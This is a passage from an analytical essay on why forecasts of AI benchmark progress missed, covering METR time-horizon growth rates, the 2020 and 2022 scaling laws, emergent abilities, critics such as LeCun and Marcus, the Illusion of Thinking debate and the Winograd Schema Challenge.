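The stale-rate error has the best support of the three, at least for forecasts of a year or less by people who follow the field. But the newest and fastest rate is not always the right one to use. Greenblatt had seen a reasonable case for a 50% horizon of eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached about 2 hours 17 minutes. Todd estimated that Mythos would have an 80% horizon of about six hours, roughly twice the figure METR published. *METR Time Horizons* made the opposite mistake, predicting that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, which had not happened by November.

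A forecaster in January 2026 could have given equal probability to doubling times of 7 and 3.5 months. Averaging the two gives 5.25 months and a predicted horizon of 24 hours, the same as Cotra's median. But the logarithm of the horizon depends on the number of doublings in a year, which is 1.7 at the slow rate and 3.4 at the fast one. Averaging those gives 2.6 doublings and a predicted horizon of 30 hours. Averaging doubling times therefore gives too much weight to slow growth, and the error is larger for longer-range forecasts.

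The forecast's range matters more than its midpoint. If the two rates are equally likely, the forecast should spread its probability around 16 and 54 hours, with some chance of growth slower or faster than either rate. The range must also widen with time, because the two rates give answers that differ 3.3-fold after one year and almost 11-fold after two.

An error in the starting figure, unlike an error in the growth rate, does not compound over time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's results with more uncertainty about how long humans take to complete the tasks. A systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version he tried. For forecasts more than about a year ahead, whether the recent growth rate will last therefore matters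 more than the latest model's exact horizon.

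## Scaling laws and the step from prediction error to ability

METR introduced its time horizon in 2025, too late to help anyone forecasting in 2021 or 2022. But those forecasters could already extend the scaling laws for language models' prediction error, which researchers at OpenAI had published in January 2020. Some forecasters may have doubted that the error would keep falling, and the scaling laws were evidence against that doubt. Others may have accepted that it would keep falling but doubted that models with lower error could do much more, which the laws didn't address.

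### The formulas of 2020 and 2022

A language model gives a probability to every token that might come next. Its *loss* is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that did come next. A model that always gave the right token a one-in-four chance would have a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39.

When compute is the only constraint, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, the loss is

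*L*(*C*) = (*C*<sub>c</sub>/*C*)<sup>0.050</sup>

where *C* is training compute and *C*<sub>c</sub> is a constant that depends on the text and how it is split into tokens. Ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10<sup>−0.050</sup>, or 0.89, so the loss falls by 11%. The pattern held over eight orders of magnitude of compute. Kaplan and his colleagues saw no sign of flattening, though they noted that the curve must flatten before the loss reaches zero. For a model with *N* parameters trained on *D* tokens, they gave

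*L*(*N*, *D*) = [(*N*<sub>c</sub>/*N*)<sup>0.8</sup> + *D*<sub>c</sub>/*D*]<sup>0.095</sup>

with *N*<sub>c</sub> at about 8.8 × 10<sup>13</sup> and *D*<sub>c</sub> at about 5.4 × 10<sup>13</sup>.

To work out how developers should spend a larger budget, Kaplan and colleagues used a separate formula based on model size and the number of training steps, and it favoured large models. Given ten times the compute, a developer following their advice would make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and concluded that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They proposed a different formula:

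*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>*α*</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>*β*</sup>

*E* is the loss of a perfect predictor, which is above zero because nobody can fully predict what a writer will say next. The second term is the penalty for limited model size, and the third is the penalty for limited training. The constants *A*, *B*, *α* and *β* come from fitting the formula to experiments.

DeepMind's published constants were wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed about 240 of the data points from a chart and found that the published formula fitted them badly, because the fitting software had stopped too early and DeepMind's paper had rounded the results. The new fit gives *E* = 1.82, *A* = 482, *B* = 2,085, *α* = 0.35 and *β* = 0.37. It implies about 20 tokens of text per parameter, the ratio DeepMind had used for its Chinchilla model, whereas the published constants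 implied about 70.

For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the corrected formula gives a loss of about 1.97 (1.82 + 0.08 + 0.08, with each term rounded). With ten times the compute, split equally between parameters and tokens, the loss would be about 1.92. The total would fall by less than 3%, but the part above *E*, the only part that developers can reduce, would fall by a third. A forecaster cannot tell from the formula which of these figures better indicates what the new model could do.

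### From loss to a test score

Loss and MMLU scores are only loosely connected, as three models that set records on the benchmark show. The losses in this table come from putting each model's size and amount of training data into the two formulas for *L*(*N*, *D*). The formulas describe different collections of text, so only losses in the same column are comparable.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Tokens (billions) | Loss, 2020 formula | Loss, corrected 2022 formula | MMLU |
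|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 | 300 | 1.73 | 2.01 | 43.9% |
| Gopher | 280 | 300 | 1.71 | 2.00 | 60.0% |
| Chinchilla | 70 | 1,400 | 1.74 | 1.97 | 67.5% |

The corrected formula gives a fall in loss of about 0.4% from GPT-3 to Gopher, yet the MMLU score rose by 16 points. From Gopher to Chinchilla, it gives a fall about three times as large, but the score rose only half as much. DeepMind trained Gopher on its own collection of text, and neither formula accounts for better data. The 2020 formula also wrongly gives Chinchilla a slightly higher loss than Gopher. Hoffmann and colleagues measured a lower loss for Chinchilla on every collection of text on which they compared the two. A forecaster who trusted the 2020 formula in August 2021 would not have predicted Chinchilla's record score, which also beat the crowd's forecast of 63.4% for June 2023.

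Loss is only loosely connected to ability, partly because it is an average over all text, and most text is easy to predict. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer and early advocate of scaling, gives an example in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay he began in 2020. A model that understands which pronoun goes with the name Janelle will write "she likes ice cream", while one that doesn't will write "he" half the time. Any reader would notice the mistake, but by his estimate getting it right lowers the average loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. An important ability can therefore appear with little change in the loss.

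Scoring rules can exaggerate the change further. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, any mistake makes the answer wrong, and the model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others. It then solves the problem with probability *p*<sup>10</sup>.

| Accuracy on each step | Accuracy on the whole problem |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 97% | 74% |

The weakest model already gets half the steps right, but a forecaster who sees only the right-hand column might conclude that it has no relevant ability. Much of the later rise in the score comes from the last few points of accuracy on each step.

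### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects dozens of cases in which small models did no better than chance and larger ones did much better. It calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extending the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. GPT-3 models could hardly add three-digit numbers until training compute reached about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. On MMLU, models trained with about 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP or less scored at about chance level, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP did far better.

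Scores that stayed flat as models grew misled experts as well as forecasters. On Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one example. OpenAI's researchers suspected that the model's design was the cause and suggested training a different kind of model. Google's PaLM later beat chance with essentially the same design and about eight times the compute.

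Techniques can also have a threshold of scale. Wei and colleagues report that asking a model to write out its reasoning helped with word problems only when the model was trained with more than about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. This threshold probably explains why writing out its reasoning lowered GPT-2's scores on MATH, though the much larger Minerva used the technique successfully.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), they argued that many of the jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring, as in the ten-step example. When they scored the same kinds of task with measures that give partial credit, most of the curves became smooth.

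Wei and his colleagues had already considered this explanation and thought it incomplete, since some of the jumps occurred on multiple-choice questions, which have no long chain of steps. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, add that a smooth measure can improve when the relevant ability has not. A model that answers "A" to every four-option question with complete confidence has learned nothing about the questions, and neither has a model that always gives each option 25%. Yet the second gets a much better Brier score, which is based on the squared error of the probabilities. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), Du's team concluded that some abilities appear only once the pretraining loss falls below a certain level, even on continuous measures.

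Both sides can be right about different tasks, and both accept that a published score can stay near zero, or near chance, and then rise quickly. Forecasters can leave open whether the jumps are "real", but they need to know whether some other measurement gives warning of them. On six of the tasks with jumps, Wei and colleagues found that the loss on the correct answers was improving while the scores were still flat. A forecaster could have seen from this that the models were getting closer, but not how much larger they had to be before the scores rose.

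### Predicting scores from smaller models

Average performance over many tasks is easier to predict than performance on a single task, because jumps in performance on different tasks occur at different model sizes and partly even out. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) examined 36 model sizes across five orders of magnitude of compute. Overall performance on MMLU and BIG-Bench, a suite of more than 200 tasks, followed a fairly smooth S-curve.

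Researchers often predict a large model's accuracy on a single benchmark in two steps, as *Signal and Noise* (2025) explains. They use small models to predict the large model's loss on the task, then convert that loss into accuracy with a second fitted curve. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) skips the loss prediction and finds that the logarithm of accuracy follows a power law in training compute if the ratio of tokens to parameters stays fixed. No single curve fits every task. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that performance on some tasks stops improving as models grow, and on a few it gets worse. Its neural network, which predicts accuracy from earlier results, had an average error of 2.0 percentage points on 66 tasks, compared with 3.6 for logistic curves.

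None of this helps much if every small model scores zero. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by making the test easier, either by showing the model part of a worked solution or by letting a stronger model influence its choice of words. The amount of help varies. In the ten-step example, a model with a 50% chance of getting each step right solves 0.1% of problems alone but 3% when given the first five steps, which is enough to measure. The paper then fits one formula to model size and amount of help together, and uses it to predict how a large model would do without help.

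They tested this on GSM8K, the set of school word problems, with a family of models trained the same way. Using only models trained with up to 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, they predicted the score of a model trained with 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to within 3 points of its actual 25.9%. An ordinary curve fitted to the same small models gave a prediction 13 points too low, and adding models trained with up to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP reduced the error only to 12 points. So even a forecaster with no prejudice against AI who carefully extended the available scores would have predicted about half the true figure.

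These results are for models that already existed, and the 3-point prediction used hints from a stronger model, which a forecaster of the most advanced systems would not have. The version with partial solutions does not need a stronger model, and someone could have tried it in 2021 because MATH comes with worked solutions. But all these methods assume that the large model has the same kind of training as the small ones. Predicting loss is a simpler task, but even there, *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) finds that the errors of DeepMind's formula grow as the gap in compute between the fitted models and the predicted one widens.

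### How the early advocates did

If disbelief in scaling laws caused the underestimates, people who believed in them should have done better. The best-known believer is Branwen, who argued in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that simple networks would develop increasingly sophisticated abilities as developers gave them more data and compute. He expected models far larger than GPT-3, and he was right at a time when many researchers thought GPT-3 was a disappointing use of money. But he admits that GPT-3 surprised him, because he had thought the curves were starting to bend. He also writes that he knows of no one who predicted its abilities quantitatively.

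He also made a mistake that shows how hard it was to reason from loss to ability. He wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, and asked what another large fall would bring. But he seems to have compared a figure in bits with one in nats, the unit based on natural logarithms. GPT-2's loss was about 2.3 nats, so the fall was only about a quarter. He did not foresee the investment either. The essay says GPT-3 was unlikely to start an arms race, but by 2022 he was listing several organisations that had built their own versions.

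In May 2022 Branwen published *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, a set of forecasts for the next two years that he has since annotated. He correctly predicted that training runs costing $10 million would become ordinary and that models would improve by training on their own output. A month before Minerva, he named mathematics as a possible surprise, though he was thinking mainly of automated theorem proving. He wrongly expected fear of bad publicity to stop large companies from giving the public direct access to their models. He also expected the largest vision models to resist deliberately altered pictures, but says this remains unproven. The Hypermind crowd had also been too optimistic about adversarial CIFAR-10. Branwen gave almost no probabilities, so nobody can score his forecasts against the crowd's.

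Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021) is a year-by-year scenario that makes 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) judges 19 of them entirely correct and seven entirely wrong. The share that was entirely correct fell from seven of nine for 2022 to seven of 16 for 2024. This is a good record for such detailed predictions, but only one reader graded them, and there is no rival scenario for comparison.

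People remember these forecasters partly because they turned out to be right. Others drew much stronger conclusions from GPT-3. *My prediction of AGI in 2021-2023* (2023) recounts its writer's 2020 announcement that artificial general intelligence was one to three years away, a prediction based partly on the fact that users kept finding prompts that made GPT-3 do things it had supposedly failed at. Accepting the scaling laws did not guarantee high expectations. *larger language models may disappoint you* sets out the argument from falling loss in detail, yet predicts that bigger models will not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not. A fair test would score everyone who cited scaling laws in 2020, including those whose forecasts are now forgotten. Without one, the record suggests that advocates were better at predicting the direction of progress, but not that they could have given accurate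 numbers.

### What the laws could support in 2021

By August 2021, a forecaster had good reason to expect that the loss of general language models would keep falling if companies kept paying for more compute. Predicting benchmark scores required a second curve relating loss to those scores, which Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* had tried to estimate in 2020 from the eight model sizes in the GPT-3 paper. He warned that the scaling laws did not directly predict benchmark scores. *Predictions for GPT-N*, a similar exercise, called it dangerous to extrapolate much further from results that covered only three orders of magnitude of model size.

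Disbelief in scaling laws therefore explains little of forecasters' two large misses in 2022. On MATH, scale alone had added only about 2 points of the 43-point gain. On MMLU, the 2020 formula gave no reason to expect Gopher's large gain, and it implied a change in the wrong direction for Chinchilla. Disbelief may have had a larger indirect effect by leading forecasters to predict low spending.

The step from loss to ability did give forecasters a reason to use wider ranges. Suppose a forecaster in 2021 had expected the next year's best model to get each step of a ten-step problem right between 80% and 97% of the time. The model's chance of solving the whole problem would then range from 11% to 74%. MATH consists largely of problems with several steps and is marked only on the final answer, yet the Hypermind crowd's 90% interval for it ended well below 50%.

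## Theoretical doubts that neural networks could reason or understand

A forecaster could accept the scaling laws and still expect larger models to stop improving on any task that needs reasoning. Since the 1980s, philosophers, linguists and AI researchers have argued that neural networks lack something essential to thought. Each of their best-known arguments includes a claim about how networks work or whether they understand anything. Some also include a claim about what networks will be able to do, and only those claims are relevant to benchmark scores.

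### Systematic thought

In 1988, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn published the argument from systematicity. They argued that a theory of the mind should explain why anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". A symbolic system would have both abilities because it represents each sentence by arranging separate symbols for John, Mary and loving, and if it can make one arrangement, it can make the other. A neural network need not have separate parts for the three, so someone could wire it to handle one sentence and not the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that networks do not explain human thought, except perhaps as the hardware on which a symbolic system runs.

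That exception removes any prediction about performance, because a network that can run a symbolic system can do whatever the system does. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) stress in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* that the debate was never about whether networks could behave systematically. They imagine a language with only four sentences. A network could store the four as a list and use them perfectly, but the list would not explain why every speaker knows all four rather than two or three.

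Critics have mostly disputed Fodor and Pylyshyn's explanation of systematic thought too. According to *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa showed that having symbols for John, Mary and loving does not guarantee systematic thought either, since a programmer can make a symbolic machine that produces "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John". Goodale and Mascarenhas accept this, but point out that such a machine needs an extra rule to block the second sentence. According to *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018), Kent Johnson doubted that human language is as systematic as Fodor and Pylyshyn assumed. Neither side's position implies anything about how a neural network would score on the MATH benchmark.

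Researchers have nevertheless used the idea to build behavioural tests of *compositional generalisation*, in which a system must combine familiar parts in new ways. In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a small network on invented languages, each with four words for coloured discs and three for operations such as "repeat three times". The examples showed one colour word only on its own, and the network then had to use it in combinations. Lake and Baroni reported that it did this about as systematically as people. Goodale and Mascarenhas found that the network struggled with rules only slightly different from those in its training, and made unsystematic errors even on familiar kinds of problem. Their result weakens the claim that networks have met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, but it is poor evidence about large language models, which learn from far more varied data.

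### Meaning and the physical world

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system cannot learn meaning from text alone. They defined meaning as the relation between an expression and what the speaker intends to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. Text contains only the expressions, so a system has no way to learn that relation from it. They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to imitate one of the two people writing to each other. The octopus manages small talk, but when the other person meets an angry bear and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, it cannot help, because it has never encountered a stick or a bear.

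Bender and Koller's claim about understanding follows from their definition, so no test score could refute it. But they also made a prediction about performance. GPT-2 could not complete the phrase "Three plus five equals", and they argued that such arithmetic was beyond any pure language model. OpenAI had already published GPT-3, whose largest version added two-digit numbers almost perfectly. The prediction probably failed because text about arithmetic contains patterns that a model can learn whether or not it understands numbers.

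The behavior of physical objects is a harder test, since writers leave out what every reader knows. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave an example in early 2022. If an object is on a table and someone pushes the table, the object moves with it. He believed that no text explained this, so a model trained on text would never learn it, however large it was. By 2023, ordinary chatbots were correctly answering what happens to the object.

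In March 2024, LeCun quantified the argument in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. A language model trained on 10<sup>13</sup> tokens of two bytes each receives 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the eyes send the brain about 20 megabytes a second, for a total of about 10<sup>15</sup> bytes, or fifty times as much. Fridman objected that language is already highly compressed. The objection is a good one for a forecaster, because counting bytes does not show which facts are missing from text.

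Other critics tested the models directly. In The Conversation, two researchers who think that understanding requires a body describe questions about unusual uses of everyday objects, such as fanning a flame with a paper map. GPT-3 did badly. GPT-4 answered all three of the questions they tried, though it had trained on images as well as text. *Testing Causal Models of Word Meaning in GPT-3 and -4* (2023) likewise found evidence in GPT-4, but none in GPT-3, that the model had learned how an object's form, history and use are causally related. *On Reality and the Limits of Language Data* (2022) found that ChatGPT did far better than earlier models on the qualities of objects, but was still at the low end of human performance on several relations between parts and wholes. The critics were largely right about the models they tested, but were mistaken whenever they took the failures to be permanent.

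LeCun's doubts have held up better for robots, which also progressed more slowly than the researchers surveyed in 2016 expected. He has since left Meta to found AMI Labs. Fortune (2026) reports that the company is building systems that learn about the world by observing it rather than by predicting text.

### Errors that compound

LeCun's other argument relies on a formula. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, supposes that each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is then

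*P* = (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>

He concluded that language models that write one token at a time were "doomed", and that only a major redesign could fix the problem.

| Error rate per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | almost 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra in LeCun's argument but points out that it assumes errors are independent and unrecoverable. LeCun stated the independence assumption openly in his slides for a later seminar, PPC Land reports. He could weaken this assumption, because an answer's accuracy would still fall exponentially with its length if the error rate varied from token to token but never dropped below some fixed value above zero.

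The second assumption is harder to defend. Suppose a model goes wrong at any token with probability *e* and, once wrong, notices and recovers at each later token with probability *r*. As the answer gets longer, the chance that the model is on the right track at any given point settles at *r*/(*e* + *r*). If *e* is 0.1% and *r* is 1%, that is 91%, whereas the table gives 0.005% for 10,000 tokens. LeCun could reply that a mistake the model later corrects never took it outside the set of correct answers. But then *e* includes only mistakes the model can't recover from, and nobody knows how rare those are.

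Even if the formula holds, it sets no limit without a value for *e*. Reducing the error rate tenfold lets a model write answers ten times as long with the same accuracy. If *e* is the error rate per minute of human work, the model succeeds half the time on tasks of about 0.69/*e* minutes. METR's finding that this length doubled every seven months would then mean that the error rate halved every seven months, so the formula is compatible with exponential growth in task length.

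In the same lecture, LeCun also listed "Reasoning, planning, math" among the things that language models were not good for, along with using tools such as calculators and search engines. Sixteen months later, models that still wrote one token at a time reached gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2026 LeCun told Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, that he believed in language models for two domains, coding and mathematics. He still thought they could not predict the consequences of actions, and still expected that training on text alone would not produce human-level AI.

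### Marcus and the wall

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and entrepreneur, has argued for more than twenty years that networks learn associations without reliably learning rules that apply to any case. He expects them to fail on unfamiliar combinations and thinks AI needs hybrid systems that also manipulate symbols. His essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" appeared in March 2022. In Fortune (2025), he quotes its main objection to scaling, that the measures which had improved with scale did not capture comprehension. He attached no score or date to the objection. Minerva's jump on MATH came less than four months after the essay, but someone who thinks benchmarks do not measure comprehension can accept that result without changing their mind.

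Marcus has defended a similar distinction between examples and the problems behind them. In 2020 he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published a list of GPT-3's mistakes. In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, a reply to Scott Alexander, Marcus conceded that newer models got some of the examples right, but maintained that the general problems with physical, biological and social reasoning remained. He may have been right, since developers can correct a published mistake without improving anything else. But a critic who chooses new examples after each release can nearly always find some failures. To settle the question, the two sides would have needed to agree in advance on how to choose new problems and what share a model had to solve.

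Marcus has been more willing than most critics to bet. In June 2022 he and the entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa offered Elon Musk a $500,000 bet that artificial general intelligence would not arrive by 2029 (Marcus, 2022). For Musk to win, AI had to pass at least three of five tests Marcus had proposed, which included answering questions about a novel and converting published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. By about January 2025, forecasters gave AI a 96% chance of passing at least three before 2030, according to Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*.

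That second bet sets a harder test for AI. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, list ten tasks. If AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Brundage wins and Marcus gives $2,000 to charity. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000. At those odds, the bet was worthwhile for Brundage only if he thought his chance of winning was above 91%. Marcus needed only a 9% chance, so his acceptance is little evidence of how confident he was. Metaculus forecasters gave him an 83% chance of winning. *2025 in AI predictions* records a more specific prediction from Marcus, that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025.

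In early 2025 Marcus reviewed his 2022 essay. He admitted that he had not anticipated Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes reports, but thought he had been right about almost everything else, including continued trouble with reasoning and false statements. Others would rate the essay's accuracy lower, and it contains no agreed criteria for settling the disagreement.

### The Illusion of Thinking

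In June 2025 the argument moved to reasoning models. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) at Apple compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models. They suspected that models had seen many benchmark problems in training, so they used four puzzles whose difficulty they could adjust. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves discs between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. A tower of *n* discs takes at least 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves. The other puzzles involved swapping two rows of checkers, ferrying pairs of people across a river and rearranging stacks of blocks. The researchers ran each model 25 times at each level of difficulty, with up to 64,000 tokens per run.

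The ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better on easy puzzles, the reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, and both kinds scored zero on hard ones. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which the reasoning models scored zero, those models began to write less, although most were well below their output limit. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi did not help. Shojaee and colleagues inferred a fundamental limit on how far such models can use additional computation to reason.

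*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) replied that the team had tested how well models write out long lists rather than how well they reason. When asked for a program that solves the 15-disc tower, several reasoning models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. Listing all 32,767 moves would exceed the 64,000-token limit even at two tokens a move. But these tests were preliminary, and the program is a standard exercise that was surely in the models' training data. The token limit also cannot explain why the models began to fail at eight discs, which take only 255 moves.

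A second criticism was that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. Six or more pairs can never cross under the rules in a boat that holds three, yet the team counted the models' answers as failures. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) repeated the tests and found that models could solve river crossings with more than 100 pairs when a solution existed. Crossings that large require a boat that holds at least four, which allows a simple strategy of sending two pairs across and bringing one back until everyone has crossed. But the models still struggled with about eight discs in the Tower of Hanoi, even when they worked in stages. In Apple's tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had also failed a river crossing with only three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

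The models of early 2025 were therefore unreliable at carrying out long, exact procedures by hand. LeCun's formula describes this case fairly well, since a model that gets 99% of moves right and never corrects itself has only an 8% chance of making 255 correct moves. But the formula does not explain why Claude sometimes made more than 100 correct moves with ten discs but went wrong before the fiftieth with twelve. The limit also did not extend to mathematics in general, as AI systems reached gold-medal level in the Olympiad the following month. Shojaee and colleagues had warned that their puzzles represent a narrow slice of reasoning.

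### The doubters' best reply

The doubters can fairly say that high scores do not refute their claims about mechanism or understanding, because a program that looked up answers in a large enough list would also score well. There is also evidence that scores overstate ability. Shojaee and colleagues note that models did worse on the 2025 edition of a school mathematics contest than on the 2024 edition, although human contestants did better. This suggests that the 2024 problems were in the models' training data.

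Their other reply is that developers succeeded by changing the systems in ways that critics had recommended. Many AI systems now write and run programs, search the web or use proof checkers, and Marcus can reasonably describe these as hybrids, although he told Communications of the ACM that combining language models with classical AI might get only part of the way. But the systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind that won Olympiad gold wrote their proofs in ordinary language without such tools. LeCun has a weaker claim to credit. In a 2024 lecture, he advised researchers to abandon reinforcement learning except to correct plans that had gone wrong, but developers used it to train the first reasoning models.

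This reply also shows why a sound criticism can lead to a bad forecast. A critic of GPT-3 describes one system or design, but a forecaster has to predict the best score of any system that developers build before the deadline. If developers fix the fault by then, a forecast that assumed it would remain will be too low, even though the criticism was correct.

### Whether the theories affected forecasts

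At least one theoretical doubt clearly led to a wrong forecast with a deadline. In 2022 Alexander wrote that image generators muddled the details of complicated scenes, but that larger models would soon stop. A reader, Vitor, replied that the mistakes went to "the very heart of the issue", because getting such scenes right required an internal model of the world. In *My Bet*, Alexander turned the disagreement into a bet on whether an image generator could draw a set of described scenes by June 2025. He claimed victory within months, withdrew the claim when readers disputed the pictures, and eventually won with a later OpenAI model.

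The larger forecasting exercises provide little evidence on whether theoretical doubts lowered forecasts, and most of it suggests they did not. People who believed that networks could not reason would have forecast a plateau on MATH, yet the Hypermind crowd expected larger gains each year. In the XPT, the domain experts were probably more familiar with these arguments than the superforecasters were, but they gave higher odds to every AI result. The team that created MATH was pessimistic about larger models because it had extrapolated GPT-2's scores, not because of a theory of meaning or symbols. The written reasons that Hadshar quotes from the XPT concern prices, budgets and past trends, but they come from questions about spending, where forecasters would have had little reason to cite Fodor and Pylyshyn.

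Theory may have influenced forecasts in ways that are harder to trace. Willison (2023) quotes the AI researcher Jeremy Howard as saying, in December 2023, that nearly everyone agreed current language models were not a path to superintelligence, and that they visibly lacked the ability to plan. A forecaster who heard this often could easily have lowered a forecast without writing down why. But Howard was talking about superintelligence, a much more distant goal than a benchmark score, and he gave no date.

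### Turning a limit into a forecast

A forecaster who takes such a theory seriously can handle it the same way as an uncertain level of spending. They can forecast a benchmark score for a fixed date, once assuming the theory is true and once assuming it is false, and weight each forecast by the probability of its assumption.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that networks cannot reason about unfamiliar problems. The chance of a score above 50% is 5% if this theory is true and 60% if it is false. The overall forecast is therefore 43.5%, which is 16.5 points lower than it would be if the forecaster had ruled the theory out. If the score then passes 50%, the forecaster should lower the theory's probability from 30% to about 3%. Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument should not affect the forecast, because a high score is equally likely whether the argument is true or false.

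The prediction also has to specify what kind of system counts. "No language model will do this" could refer to a model that has only learned to predict text, one with further training, or one that can run programs, and the three may deserve very different probabilities. Fixing the number of attempts helps, as does drawing new problems after the model's release. If the result depends on judgement, the forecaster should name the judges beforehand, as Marcus and Brundage did.

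## Benchmarks that were easier than they looked

Marcus and other critics have often responded to high scores by saying that the test was poor. If they are right, forecasters may have judged AI systems' abilities correctly but predicted scores that were too low, because the tests required less ability than they expected. A benchmark can be easier than it looks in two ways, which have different implications for forecasting.

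The *flawed-test* explanation is that models pass a test without having the ability it was meant to measure, which leads to a test error. They may use a shortcut, such as a word in the question that usually appears with the right answer. They may have seen the questions and answers during training, which researchers call *contamination*. Or developers may have tuned them so narrowly to one kind of question that the skill doesn't carry over to others. The *misjudged-difficulty* explanation is that models do have the ability, but forecasters thought it was far off because the task is hard for people. This misjudgment leads to a conversion error.

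New questions help to separate the two. Let *f* be the forecast, *s* the score on the public benchmark and *s*′ the same model's score on new, equally hard questions that it cannot have seen. The miss then splits into two parts:

*s* − *f* = (*s* − *s*′) + (*s*′ − *f*)

If the forecast was 40%, and the model scored 70% on the public questions and 65% on new ones, contamination and narrow tuning account for 5 points of the 30-point miss. The other 25 reflect ability that the forecaster did not expect. Comparing the two scores can miss shortcuts, since some work just as well on new questions in the same style. Researchers have to detect those by altering the questions so that the shortcut gives a wrong answer.

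### The Winograd Schema Challenge

The best evidence for the flawed-test explanation comes from a test of common sense that the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed in 2011. One of its questions asks what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large." Changing "large" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. The two sentences in each pair differ by only a word or two, so a clue in the words they share points to the right answer in one sentence and the wrong answer in the other. Guessing scores 50%, and people score about 95%.

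Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), a group that includes Marcus and two of the test's developers, recount what happened next in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. The knowledge the test required seemed far beyond the technology of the time, and for years it was. At a contest in 2016, the best of six systems scored 58% on a set of similar pronoun questions. In 2018, systems based on a leading language model still did no better than guessing. But the record on the main set of 273 sentences reached 72.5% in May 2019 and 90.1% that November.

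A few people had expected programs to solve the test. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis that it would inspire "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" that solved the puzzles without any understanding. Two months later the researcher Ed Hovy said that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably work out how to solve it. Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the system that scored 72.5%. Hofstadter and Hovy made the better forecast because they distrusted the test. A forecaster who suspects that a benchmark has shortcuts should therefore predict higher scores on it, while treating those scores as weaker evidence of understanding.

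It is less clear how much the shortcuts contributed. One team found that simple word associations solve 37 of the 273 sentences. For example, people talk about repairing a roof more often than repairing a tree. But a system that got those 37 right and guessed the rest would score only about 57%. The system that scored 90.1% must have answered at least 88% of the other 236 correctly. A second team blamed high scores on lenient scoring, subtler clues and leakage from the large collections of text used in training, and found that scores dropped significantly when it corrected for all three. Leakage was possible because most of the sentences had been on the web for years.

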